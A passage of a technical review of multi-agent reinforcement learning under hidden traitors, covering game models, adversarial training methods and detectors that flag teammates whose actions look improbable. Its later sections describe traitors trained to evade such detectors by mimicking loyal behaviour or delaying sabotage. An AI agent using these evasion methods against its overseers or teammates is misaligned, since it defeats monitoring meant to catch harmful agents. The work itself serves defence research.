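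If the courier's choice is predictable, the traitor blocks that door and the team earns 0. Suppose instead that the courier takes door 1 with probability $p$, and the traitor must choose a door without seeing the result. The courier gets through with probability $1-p$ if the traitor blocks door 1, and $p$ if it blocks door 2. The courier's guaranteed expected reward is the smaller of these, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The traitor can also limit any courier to 0.5 by blocking each door with equal probability, so the value of the game is 0.5.

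If the traitor sees which door the courier has chosen, it blocks that door every time, so the value is 0 even if the courier chose at random. If the traitor sees the choice only with probability $q$, the value is $(1-q)/2$, so even a partial leak lowers the value.

Randomising therefore protects a team only while the outcome is secret. Many trained teams don't randomise once deployed. A QMIX agent, for example, normally picks the action with the highest estimated value. A traitor that has a copy of such a policy and can work out what its teammate is observing can compute the teammate's next move, which puts it in the same position as a traitor that sees the plan.

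### The Byzantine team model

In Sun and Wang's main model, a central policy observes a public state $s$ and announces a planned joint action $a$. A hidden group of traitors, the coalition $B$, sees the plan and replaces its own part with $u$. The executed action is $a \oplus_B u$, which leaves the loyal agents' actions unchanged. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not who the traitors are or what they did. The coalition can have any number of members, and the model needs no prior over who they are.

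Sun and Wang prove that, for any coalition, this is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process. After each action in such a process, an imaginary opponent chooses a probability distribution over the reward and next state from a set of possible distributions. Each distribution in the set corresponds to something the coalition could do, including acting at random. The opponent's choice for one state and plan doesn't restrict its choice for any other.

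A planner who knew the coalition and the rules of the environment could therefore calculate the best guaranteed return by working backwards from the final step $H$:

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R + V_{h+1}(S') \mid s,\, a \oplus_B u\big], \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

For each plan, the coalition picks the most harmful replacement, and the team picks the plan with the highest value against that replacement. The team can achieve this value with a deterministic policy that depends only on the current step and state.

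A coalition that can't see the plan has to use the same mixture of replacements against every plan. The team may then need to randomise, as in the door game.

### Learning without knowing the coalition

The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know the coalition or how the environment works. It plays $K$ episodes against the same coalition and tries to do nearly as well as the planner who knows both. Sun and Wang measure its shortfall with the security regret,

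$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v^\star - W(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $v^\star$ is the best guaranteed return, and $W(\pi_k)$ is what the policy in episode $k$ would earn if the coalition did its worst.

The coalition may not actually do its worst, so the security regret has two parts. Writing $m_k$ for the policy's expected return against what the coalition really does,

$$v^\star - W(\pi_k) = (v^\star - m_k) + \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big).$$

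The last term is the response gap, the further damage the coalition could have done.

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between relying on a teammate and working alone, the teammate is a traitor that is still cooperating. Working alone guarantees a reward of 4, the highest guarantee available. Relying on the traitor earns 10 while it cooperates, but guarantees only 0. An agent that relies on the traitor therefore appears to earn 6 more per episode than the secure option, even though its security regret is 4 and its response gap is 10.

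Sun and Wang prove that no learner can avoid this problem in general. They construct two environments in which a loyal agent chooses between two actions, only one of which protects the team from an attack. The protective action is different in each environment, but the traitor never attacks, so the team always earns the maximum and never learns which action protects it. In at least one of the environments, the team's expected security regret is $K/2$ or more.

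This holds even if the team knows which member is the traitor. The team still doesn't know what the traitor could do, and it can't learn this while the traitor behaves well. This is a more serious version of the waiting problem, because here the team is no better prepared however many episodes the traitor waits.

Their positive result allows for the response gap. The learner's expected security regret is at most

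$$\tilde O\big(H^2 S\sqrt{AK}\big) + \text{the expected total response gap},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. If the coalition always does its worst, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from the logarithms. The learner achieves this without ever identifying the traitors.

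The bound is still far from practical use. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so total regret can't exceed $HK$ whatever the learner does. With Sun and Wang's published constants, their bound falls below $HK$ only after about 84 billion episodes, even for a tiny problem with ten steps, ten states and two agents with two actions each. Such constants are usually loose, and a real learner might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

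The number of joint actions is also a problem for larger teams, since eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million of them. The learner also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem before every episode. Sun and Wang assume that it can, but they do not show that any algorithm can do so in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size).

This model differs most from the teams in the experiments in using a central policy, where one planner sees the whole state and chooses everyone's actions. Sun and Wang say they assume this for simplicity. The assumption could suit a dispatcher that sends orders to a fleet, as long as the attacker can't take over the dispatcher, but it doesn't suit agents that each see part of a battlefield and decide for themselves. Unlike a central planner, decentralised teams that learn with a traitor present also need conditions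 on who can communicate with whom.

Some work falls between these two models. According to Sun and Wang, Nika and colleagues (2024) extended the Bayesian approach to games in which agents can have different rewards, and to cases where up to a set number of agents are corrupted.

### When everyone knows who the adversary is

The problem is computationally easier when the adversary's identity is known. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies a team with a shared reward facing a single known adversary, which gains whatever the team loses. All the players see the state, and the team members don't communicate.

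They present the first algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each team member makes a small improvement to its own policy.
2. The adversary switches to its best response to the team's new policies.
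3. After many rounds of this, the algorithm keeps a team policy that small changes can barely improve, and solves a linear program to find a matching policy for the adversary.

The door game shows why the last step is necessary. If the courier picks a door at random, always blocking door 1 is a best response for the adversary. But it isn't part of an equilibrium, because the courier would then always take door 2. The adversary also has to randomise, and the linear program finds the right mixture.

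The running time depends on the sum of the agents' action counts rather than their product. For eight agents with ten actions each, the sum is 80, while the product is 100 million. The running time also grows polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, which is acceptable for rough answers but slow for very precise ones.

Finding a precise equilibrium is probably hard for any algorithm. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for one-shot games, finding an equilibrium to high precision is complete for continuous local search, the class of problems that can be solved by improving a smooth function until no small step helps. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for complete problems.

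An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the team, either. Suppose two couriers have to take the same door, and the adversary again blocks one. If both head for door 1 and the adversary blocks it, the team earns 0. Neither courier can improve this by switching alone, since they would then be at different doors, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If each courier flips its own coin instead, both pick the unblocked door with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

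That 0.25 is the best the team can guarantee without coordinating. Such a solution is called a team-maxmin equilibrium, and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. But Anagnostides and colleagues note from earlier work that computing a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. The efficient algorithm instead computes a Nash equilibrium that may be much worse for the team.

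These hardness results also apply to hidden traitors, because a known adversary is the special case in which the team is certain who the traitor is. The efficient algorithm doesn't automatically apply to them, because it requires knowing which player is the adversary. It also assumes that everyone sees the state. Anagnostides and colleagues left open in 2023 the complexity of games with several players on both sides.

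The couriers could do better than 0.25 if they had a secret in common:

| How the two couriers choose | What the adversary sees | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each flips its own coin | Neither result | 0.25 |
| Both follow one shared coin | Not the result | 0.5 |
| Both follow one shared coin | The result | 0 |

With unrestricted communication, the team can act as a single player, and the game becomes a two-player contest that is much easier to solve. A shared coin gives the couriers the same advantage here, as long as they can keep the result from the adversary. A team with a hidden traitor can't easily do that, because the loyal agents don't know whom to leave out, and if they share the result with every teammate, the traitor sees it too.

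## Experiments with teams trained to withstand a traitor

Loyal agents don't know which teammate to leave out, so the usual defence is to let the team practise with traitors in its ranks. This is called adversarial training. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. At the start of each practice episode, pick which members the adversary controls. Sometimes it controls none.
2. Play the episode. The loyal members follow the team's policy, and the adversary chooses the actions of the members it controls.
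3. Update the adversary to lower the team's return.
4. Update the team's policy to raise it, then start again.

The adversary has to keep changing, or the team may learn to counter only one attack, as happened with Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner. For the same reason, the most informative test of a finished team is to freeze it and train a new traitor against it.

An adversary can also be too strong. If a task needs every team member, an adversary that refuses to help leaves the others with nothing to learn from the episode. The methods differ largely in how they limit the adversary.

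### Early ways of holding the adversary back

M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits how far each action can go wrong. It builds on MADDPG, an older algorithm that trains each agent with a critic that sees everyone's actions. When M3DDPG trains agent $i$, it assumes that all the other agents' actions have shifted slightly in the most harmful direction:

$$\min_{\epsilon}\; Q_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i} + \epsilon), \qquad \text{with the size of } \epsilon \text{ limited.}$$

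Every teammate is therefore slightly adversarial, whereas a traitor can do anything while the rest of the team stays loyal. Raising the limit on perturbations doesn't solve this. When Li and colleagues, who designed the Bayesian game, used M3DDPG as a baseline, they found that large perturbations stopped it from learning fully cooperative tasks. They therefore used the largest value that still allowed full cooperation, which was only 0.01 in StarCraft. They also had to apply the perturbation to action probabilities, because M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions. Its poor results in their tests are weak evidence of how well it works in the settings it was made for.

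Phan and colleagues (2020 and 2021) trained with mixed teams of loyal and adversarial agents, which is much closer to the traitor problem. But the loyal agents don't estimate who the adversary is, so Li and colleagues classify the approach as ex ante robustness, which relies on prior probabilities alone.

ROMANCE, by Yuan and colleagues (2023), trains a team against an evolving population of attackers. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the attackers' training loss as

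$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{\text{div}}(\phi),$$

where $m$ is the number of attackers and $\phi_j$ are the settings of attacker $j$. The first term trains each attacker to reduce the team's return. The second rewards the population for containing attackers that behave differently from one another, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters. A varied population makes it harder for the team to get by with one narrow counter.

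### How EIR-MAPPO works

Li and colleagues built EIR-MAPPO to approximate ex interim robustness, in which agents act on their current beliefs about who the traitor is. The algorithm adds a belief network and an adversary to MAPPO.

Half of the practice episodes have no traitor. In the other half, one member is the traitor. Each member is equally likely to be chosen, so in a team of four, each agent is the traitor in 12.5% of episodes. Limiting how often traitors appear keeps the team practising normal cooperation.

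**The belief network.** Each agent has a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Its output is the estimated probability $p$ that a given member is the traitor. The simulator knows the truth, so the network can learn from the loss

$$-\theta \log p - (1-\theta)\log(1-p),$$

where $\theta$ is 1 for a traitor and 0 for a loyal agent. If the network gives a teammate an 80% chance of being the traitor, the loss is 0.22 if that is right and 1.61 if the teammate is loyal. After deployment, the agent no longer has the true answers, but it can still run the network on what it observes.

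**The critic.** The critic $Q^i(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}, b^i)$ estimates the return from state $s$, given the actions actually executed and agent $i$'s belief $b^i$. It learns by comparing its estimate with the reward it gets plus its estimate for the next step:

$$\big(R(s,\bar{\mathbf{a}}) + \gamma Q^i(s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}', b'^i) - Q^i(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}, b^i)\big)^2.$$

(The published formula has two of these signs reversed, which is presumably a misprint.)

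**The policies.** The loyal policy $\pi$ depends on the agent's history and belief. The adversary's policy $\hat\pi$ depends on its history and everyone's true type. Their updates follow the directions

$$(1-\theta^i)\,\nabla\log\pi(a^i \mid H^i, b^i)\,Q^i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\theta^i\,\nabla\log\hat\pi(\hat a^i \mid H^i, \theta)\,Q^i.$$

The factors $(1-\theta^i)$ and $\theta^i$ determine whether the loyal policy or the adversary learns from agent $i$'s actions. When agent $i$ is the traitor, the adversary's action replaces the loyal one, so only the adversary learns. The minus sign makes the adversary learn to reduce the return.

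The convergence proof requires the adversary to learn much faster than the team, so that the team always trains against something close to the worst attack on its current policy rather than an attack on an older one. Li and colleagues kept the two learning rates equal and updated the adversary more often, because they found that giving it a higher learning rate could make training unstable and needed a lot of tuning. The team's policy changed once every five rounds in the foraging and StarCraft experiments, and once every ten in the matrix game.

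Li and colleagues say that the proof still applies, but it assumes that the ratio between the two speeds tends to zero, while the experiments kept it fixed. The proof also assumes that the critic learns faster than both policies. In the published pseudocode, the critic is updated only in the same rounds as the team's policy, so it learns more slowly than the adversary. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore its test results rather than the proof.

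### Testing EIR-MAPPO against fresh traitors

Li and colleagues trained five teams per environment from different random seeds. They then froze each team, including its belief networks, and trained a new traitor to control each member in turn. That gave ten attacks in the two-agent matrix game and twenty in each of the other environments, where the teams had four members. The twenty results aren't independent, because each team was attacked four times.

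In the matrix game, two agents choose actions for 100 rounds. They score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. A traitor that can predict its teammate can make every round fail, but a teammate that chooses at random still succeeds half the time. The best guaranteed score against a traitor is therefore 50, and random choice is the right defence, as it is for the courier in the two-door game. MADDPG agents choose deterministically, so they aren't suited to this defence.

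In Level-Based Foraging, four agents collect food on a 12-by-12 grid, and some of the food takes several agents to lift. Li and colleagues turned off collisions so that a traitor couldn't just block its teammates.

The StarCraft map, 4m vs 3m, pits four marines against three enemies. With one marine as the traitor, the three loyal marines face an equal number of enemies, and a good team can still win. In many earlier attack experiments, by contrast, losing one unit was enough to lose the battle.

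EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible reward against the fresh traitors in all three environments. It did about as well as an ideal version that knew the true types, and better than EAR-MAPPO, the version with no belief network. EIR-MAPPO and EAR-MAPPO are otherwise the same algorithm, so the difference in their rewards is good evidence that the beliefs helped.

In the StarCraft replays, a traitor moving down the map drew two MADDPG marines out of the battle and left the last one facing three enemies. In an EAR-MAPPO game, the traitor advanced, and two half-health marines retreated as if help had arrived, exposing a weaker teammate. The EIR-MAPPO marines kept their fire focused, and a healthy one moved forward to shield two that were badly hurt. These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that the belief network helps agents decide whose movements to ignore.

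The main gains in average reward over the baselines were 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. These averages cover a range of threats, including randomly acting teammates, altered observations and traitors trained against other teams, so they don't isolate the gain against a newly trained traitor. The matrix game average is also hard to interpret because a predictable strategy can beat a random one by luck when the attack is weak.

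The tests don't show whether any of the new traitors learned to evade detection by the belief network by acting loyal until a decisive moment. They also used only one traitor, in a team of at most four. In a larger team, an agent has more teammates to track and sees less of each, and several traitors could make a loyal agent look suspicious.

### Training for broken cooperation

IBAL, a method from Lee and colleagues, attacks the links between agents rather than the team's reward directly. In each training episode, it randomly splits the team into two groups and then interferes in two ways.

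It hides the groups from each other by setting parts of the agents' observations to zero. To choose which parts, it estimates the mutual information between each number in an agent's observation and the actions of the other group, then zeroes the numbers with the highest values. In StarCraft, these were the numbers that describe the other group's units.

It also replaces some of the smaller group's actions with the action from which an observer can learn least about what the other group is doing. In the battles Lee and colleagues examined, this made units retreat, as Lin and colleagues' traitorous Stalker also learned to do.

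IBAL increases the difficulty as the team improves. When the team's success rate reaches 80%, the maximum probability of replacing an action rises by 10% of its current value. The smaller group contains at most half of the team, and on some maps at most one agent. Lee and colleagues prove that the team can treat all this interference as part of its environment, so an ordinary algorithm such as QMIX can learn from it.

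They compared IBAL with QMIX teams trained in other ways, including ROMANCE and WALL. WALL is trained against the Wolfpack attack, which hits one agent and then the agents that come to help it. The table gives win rates on three of the six StarCraft maps, averaged over five seeds. "EGA" is the type of attack used to train ROMANCE, and "IB" is IBAL's own interaction-breaking attack.

| Map | Training | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | IB | One unit missing |
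|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | Plain QMIX | 97.6% | 53.8% | 39.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| | ROMANCE | 97.9% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| | WALL | 98.9% | 87.5% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| | IBAL | 99.5% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| 8m | Plain QMIX | 92.8% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| | ROMANCE | 98.1% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| | WALL | 96.5% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
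| | IBAL | 99.3% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| MMM | Plain QMIX | 98.6% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| | ROMANCE | 94.8% | 88.5% | 57.2% | 4.2% | 71.9% |
| | WALL | 95.9% | 92.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% | 77.1% |
| | IBAL | 99.7% | 92.7% | 84.4% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Teams tend to do best against the attack they trained on, which makes overall averages misleading. Across all six maps and all attack conditions, including no attack, IBAL's average win rate is about 13 points above WALL's. If we leave out the two attacks these teams trained on, Wolfpack and interaction-breaking, the lead shrinks to about 3 points.

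The results with a missing unit are much more impressive. On 8m, the plain team lost 79.5 points when one of its eight marines was removed, while the IBAL team lost only 12.3. Seven marines can evidently beat eight if they have learned to manage without a full team. Much of the withdrawal loss therefore comes from how the team was trained.

With one of three marines missing on the 3m map, IBAL won only 25% of battles. With two units missing, no method could solve the four smallest maps, although IBAL still won 71% on 1c3s5z and 58.1% on MMM. Lee and colleagues also used tests with a missing unit to examine how large the smaller group should be, and they say they chose their settings from such experiments. Choosing settings this way could have favoured IBAL somewhat, though probably not enough to explain its lead of more than 60 points on 8m.

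In ablations on 8m with one unit missing, removing either the observation attack or the action attack substantially lowered the win rate, which suggests that both are needed. Hiding randomly chosen parts of the observations still helped, but less than hiding the informative ones.

It is less clear how well IBAL would resist a real traitor. Lee and colleagues generated the test attacks with new random seeds, but their comparison does not include an unrestricted traitor trained from scratch to minimise the finished team's return. EGA learns when to attack, then picks the action with the lowest value according to the team's own estimates. Lee and colleagues point out that QMIX can estimate the value of bad actions poorly, so these attacks often just make a unit move back and forth. A high win rate against EGA may therefore mean that the attack was weak.

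The interaction-breaking attack isn't a substitute either, because it blanks out observations, which a traitor can't do, and on the three largest maps it replaced an attacked unit's action only a quarter of the time during testing. The missing-unit results are probably the most relevant for traitors, because they show how the team copes with one that leaves, though not with one that stays and misleads it.

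### When the adversary won't play

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) address the problem of an adversary that is too strong. They call this problem self-sabotage because the adversary also ruins its own reward in the original game.

Their example is a small game like this one, where both players receive the amount shown:

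| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E. The victim gets −1 whatever it does, so it never learns anything.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

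$O_i$ is the adversary's goal, here to make the victim fail, and $\text{BR}$ is the set of policies that do best with the imagined partner $\pi'_{-i}$. E is never a best response, so the rule no longer allows it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still play D, because D is the right choice with a partner that plays B. The victim can learn from this, since choosing A and B equally often earns it 0.5 on average with any partner the rule permits.

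Checking this condition for a neural network would be hard, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces it indirectly. The adversary trains only to score well with a partner called the manipulator. The manipulator trains to make the adversary a teammate that the victim does badly with. It calculates how changing its own behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step, and how well the updated adversary would then do with the victim. The manipulator is discarded after training.

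In a two-player cooking game called Overcooked, the victim policy scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary found in this way. The victim relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary went anticlockwise. Going anticlockwise is sensible when both cooks do it, so the low score reflects a real weakness in the victim.

Another experiment used a two-player game in which the agents earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing each other's positions. Lauffer and colleagues froze several trained victims and measured their average reward against different fresh adversaries:

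| How the victim trained | Unrestricted adversary | Restricted: lowest reward | Restricted: highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational regret training | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The "highest regret" adversary looks for behaviour that the victim handles badly but another player would handle well. Ordinary adversarial training failed completely, as expected from the small game. Victims trained with the two rational versions withstood both restricted attacks.

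The top row shows the risk of testing against only one attack. The self-trained victim looks almost invulnerable to the adversary that minimises the victim's reward, but the regret-based adversary cut that reward to 0.16. Both adversaries obeyed the same restriction, so the first must have missed a weakness that the second found.

### Does the restriction cover a real traitor?

Every victim scored zero against the unrestricted adversary, which collected no coins. A real traitor could do the same, so training with rational adversaries does not guarantee protection against one.

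In this game, though, the restriction rules out nothing useful. The reward requires both players, so if one refuses to cooperate, the other has no good move to learn, whatever the training.

A larger team, however, may be able to win without the traitor. In the 4m vs 3m battle, the three loyal marines can do so, and they can therefore learn from practising with a traitor that runs away or tries to lead them off. An adversary restricted to sensible teamwork might never do either. Lauffer and colleagues tested only two-player games, where this problem doesn't arise because a traitor leaves just one loyal agent.

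How much sabotage the rule excludes also depends on which hypothetical partners it allows. Suppose a partner does all the work itself as long as its teammate stays in a corner, and stops working otherwise. Standing in the corner is then a best response, though a normal team would see it as desertion. If agents can see each other, a strange enough partner can make a lot of harmful behaviour "rational". In the coin game, the players couldn't see each other's positions, so a partner had less to react to. In practice, what the rule excludes also depends on which partners the manipulator can find.

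Rational adversaries are best suited to finding failures that look like misunderstandings, such as two cooks who each expect the other to move. A traitor might well choose such behaviour to avoid notice, because it could pass for an honest difference in habits. But if the traitor doesn't mind being noticed, it has no reason to limit itself to such behaviour. Defending against it then requires either training with unrestricted adversaries, in tasks that the remaining members can still complete, or a separate detector that identifies the traitor.

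### What robustness costs a loyal team

Lauffer and colleagues' small game shows how robustness can reduce a team's reward. Two players that settle on A and C earn 1 every time. A player that mixes A and B to guard against other partners earns only 0.5, even with a teammate that would have adapted to either choice.

The experiments in larger environments mostly showed no such loss of cooperation. Li and colleagues found that EIR-MAPPO cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO when everyone was loyal. In theory, the belief network should make this possible, because an agent that recognises its teammates as loyal can go back to cooperating with them. But they chose the final policy from saved versions of the team that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward, which explains part of the result. Without that selection, the loss might be larger.

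Without an attack, IBAL won more often than plain QMIX on all six original StarCraft maps. The gap was largest on 8m, where IBAL won 99.3% of games and QMIX won 92.8%. Practice with disrupted teammates may have exposed the agents to more varied situations, making them better players in general. In five-agent foraging, IBAL succeeded 83% of the time and plain QMIX 80%. With ten agents, plain QMIX reached 97%, and no other method beat it.

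Win rates near 100% aren't a sensitive measure of how much training against a traitor hurts a team's performance. A cautious team might win just as often but more slowly or with heavier losses, and a small drop in performance could go unnoticed on an easy map.

Adversarial training can also harm a team's performance. In the neutral-agent experiments, a StarCraft team that had practised against three fixed outsiders won far less often without them. EIR-MAPPO and IBAL both mix easier episodes with harder ones and change their attacks during training. This may explain why they avoided such a loss, but no experiment has directly compared their approach with training against fixed outsiders.

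### How much depends on tuning and the type of disturbance

Some of the differences between these methods could come from ordinary training settings. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments to see how much such settings matter in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids, using three common algorithms and changing one setting at a time.

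The researchers measured robustness and resilience. Robustness is the team's return during a disturbance, such as a traitor's attack. Resilience is the team's return after the disturbance stops, for example because someone removes the traitor, starting from the state the disturbance left the team in.

The settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. On average, picking the best settings for each task improved cooperation by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. When Li, Mao and colleagues applied the settings to ERNIE, a defence that discourages policies from changing sharply when observations change a little, its robustness rose by 65.8%.

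These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same measures they reported. We also can't compare them directly with EIR-MAPPO's gains, which come from different tasks. Still, a 35% improvement from tuning alone is larger than any of EIR-MAPPO's three headline gains over its baselines. A new defence needs to beat baselines tuned just as much.

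Li, Mao and colleagues recommend letting the critic learn faster than the policy and saving the best version of a team instead of the last one. They also found that three standard techniques often hurt performance: sharing one network among all agents, a common way of estimating how good an action was (GAE), and rescaling the critic's targets (PopArt). EIR-MAPPO and the MAPPO-based methods it was compared with used all three, with the same learning rate for the critic and the policy. The shared settings made the comparison fair in that sense, but better ones might have changed the gaps between the methods. In StarCraft, though, sharing a network helped, and GAE and PopArt made little difference.

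Teams that coped well with altered actions didn't reliably cope with altered observations or a changed environment. How well a team coped with small disturbances to every agent was also a poor predictor of how well it coped with a larger disturbance to one. Li, Mao and colleagues use this to explain why M3DDPG has trouble with a single badly behaved teammate. They call the different types of disturbance "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that correlations differ between groups of disturbances, not that they are zero.

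They also cite EIR-MAPPO as a defence that handles altered actions but remains vulnerable to altered observations. But the original EIR-MAPPO paper, which shares several researchers with the newer study, reports that the method stayed robust to altered observations it had never trained on. The earlier tests used small teams in simple games and the newer study used different tasks, so claims about resistance to other types of attack need testing in each new setting.

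None of the study's 13 disturbances is as severe as a full traitor. Attacks on one agent's actions gave the harmful policy a weight of 20% and the agent's normal policy a weight of 80%. Even within this mild range, the link between cooperation and robustness weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Tuning a team to cooperate better may protect it from small faults, but it is a poor substitute for testing the team against a traitor that controls every action of one member.

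## Experiments on detecting a traitor from its behaviour

A robust team can limit the damage a traitor does, but it may still be better off knowing which member is the traitor, so that someone can remove or replace it. The teammates are in a good position to find out, since they can watch what each member does. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector on this idea. Each agent predicts its teammates' actions and flags any teammate that keeps doing improbable things. (For language-model agents, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) looks for unusual activity inside the agents' own networks instead.)

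### Scoring a teammate's actions

Once the team's policies are fixed, each agent trains one predictor per teammate on 20,000 episodes of normal play. The predictor is a recurrent network that uses only the observer's own history. At step $t$, agent $i$'s network gives $p_t^{ij}(a)$, the probability that teammate $j$ takes action $a$. The observer compares this with the action $a_t^j$ that the teammate actually takes and averages the result over the last $w$ steps:

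$$c_t^{ij} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log\frac{p_l^{ij}(a_l^j)}{\max_a p_l^{ij}(a)}.$$

If this normality score falls below a threshold, the observer flags the teammate.

Suppose the network gives attacking a probability of 0.6, advancing 0.3 and retreating 0.01. Attacking then scores 0, advancing −0.69 and retreating −4.09. Dividing by the highest probability keeps a teammate from looking suspicious just because it is hard to predict. If ten actions are equally likely, for example, all of them score 0.

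The observer has to know which action its teammate took. A StarCraft unit can normally see an ally's action only when that ally is nearby, so a traitor that walks away could leave its teammates without evidence unless the team shares its actions in some other way.

### Detection rates and delays

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft maps, a game called Tag in which three agents chase a prey, and a foraging game with five agents. In each, they attacked one team member by either replacing its actions with those of a traitor trained to minimise the team's reward or altering its observations with Lin and colleagues' method.

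They report the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of attacked episodes detected against the share of clean episodes wrongly flagged as the detection threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | 2s3z | MMM | Tag | Foraging |
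|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained traitor | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Altered observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

On the MMM map, where a battle can last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack started at a random point in the first half of the battle, detection took up to about 20 steps. In Tag, detection took a larger share of the 25-step episodes. Tag has only five actions, and at the start they are all almost equally likely, so early sabotage looks much like normal play.

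These figures come from averaging over the whole episode so far, so a traitor's past good behaviour offsets its later sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal play scores −0.2 per step, sabotage scores −3, and an agent is flagged when its average falls below −1. A traitor that attacks immediately is flagged after one step. If it behaves normally for 20 steps first, it is flagged after nine steps of attack, and if it behaves normally for 60, after 25. A shorter window would limit this effect, but the average would fluctuate more, so keeping false alarms at 1% would require a lower threshold. Kazari and colleagues found that detection was slower with short windows.

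The same researchers changed this in a later detector for continuous actions, such as motor forces. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with a running total called CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max\Big\{0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - \kappa\Big\}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for the latest action, $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score in normal play, and $\kappa$ is a small allowance for noise. Since the total can't go below zero, a traitor can't behave well at first to offset later harmful actions.

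This detector predicts actions with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over several quantities at once. If the prediction is right, a loyal agent's score for an action made up of $d$ numbers has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$ in every situation. A second running total is used to flag scores that are too high. An agent that always took the most likely action would always score 0, which is suspicious because loyal agents' actions vary.

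### A traitor that knows about the detector

The 2023 experiments also included a traitor that could read its teammates' predictions. Its reward at each step was

$$-R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z_t^i,$$

where $z_t^i$ is the score that observer $i$ gives its latest action and $\lambda_i$ sets how much the traitor gains by looking normal. With every $\lambda_i$ at zero, this is the ordinary trained traitor.

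In StarCraft and Tag, traitors that were harder to detect did less damage. To stay hidden, they had to act much like the loyal agent they had replaced, which helped the team succeed. In foraging, however, one traitor did as much damage as the unrestricted one, while the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may not see enough of the same things to judge each other, or that the task may need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. For instance, a forager that reaches the food but doesn't lift it at the right moment would behave normally for most of the episode.

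The 2025 study gives figures for four simulations, including a version of Tag with continuous actions. The table shows the team's average reward, with the detector's AUC in brackets. Kazari and colleagues report two detector-aware traitors per simulation, and the table includes the less damaging of the two.

| Simulation | No attack | Trained traitor | Detector-aware traitor | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
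| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −89.6 (0.954) | −75.6 (0.995) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 69.2 (0.968) | 68.1 (0.843) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.1 (0.912) | 30.4 (0.677) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 139.3 (0.876) | 202.1 (0.997) |

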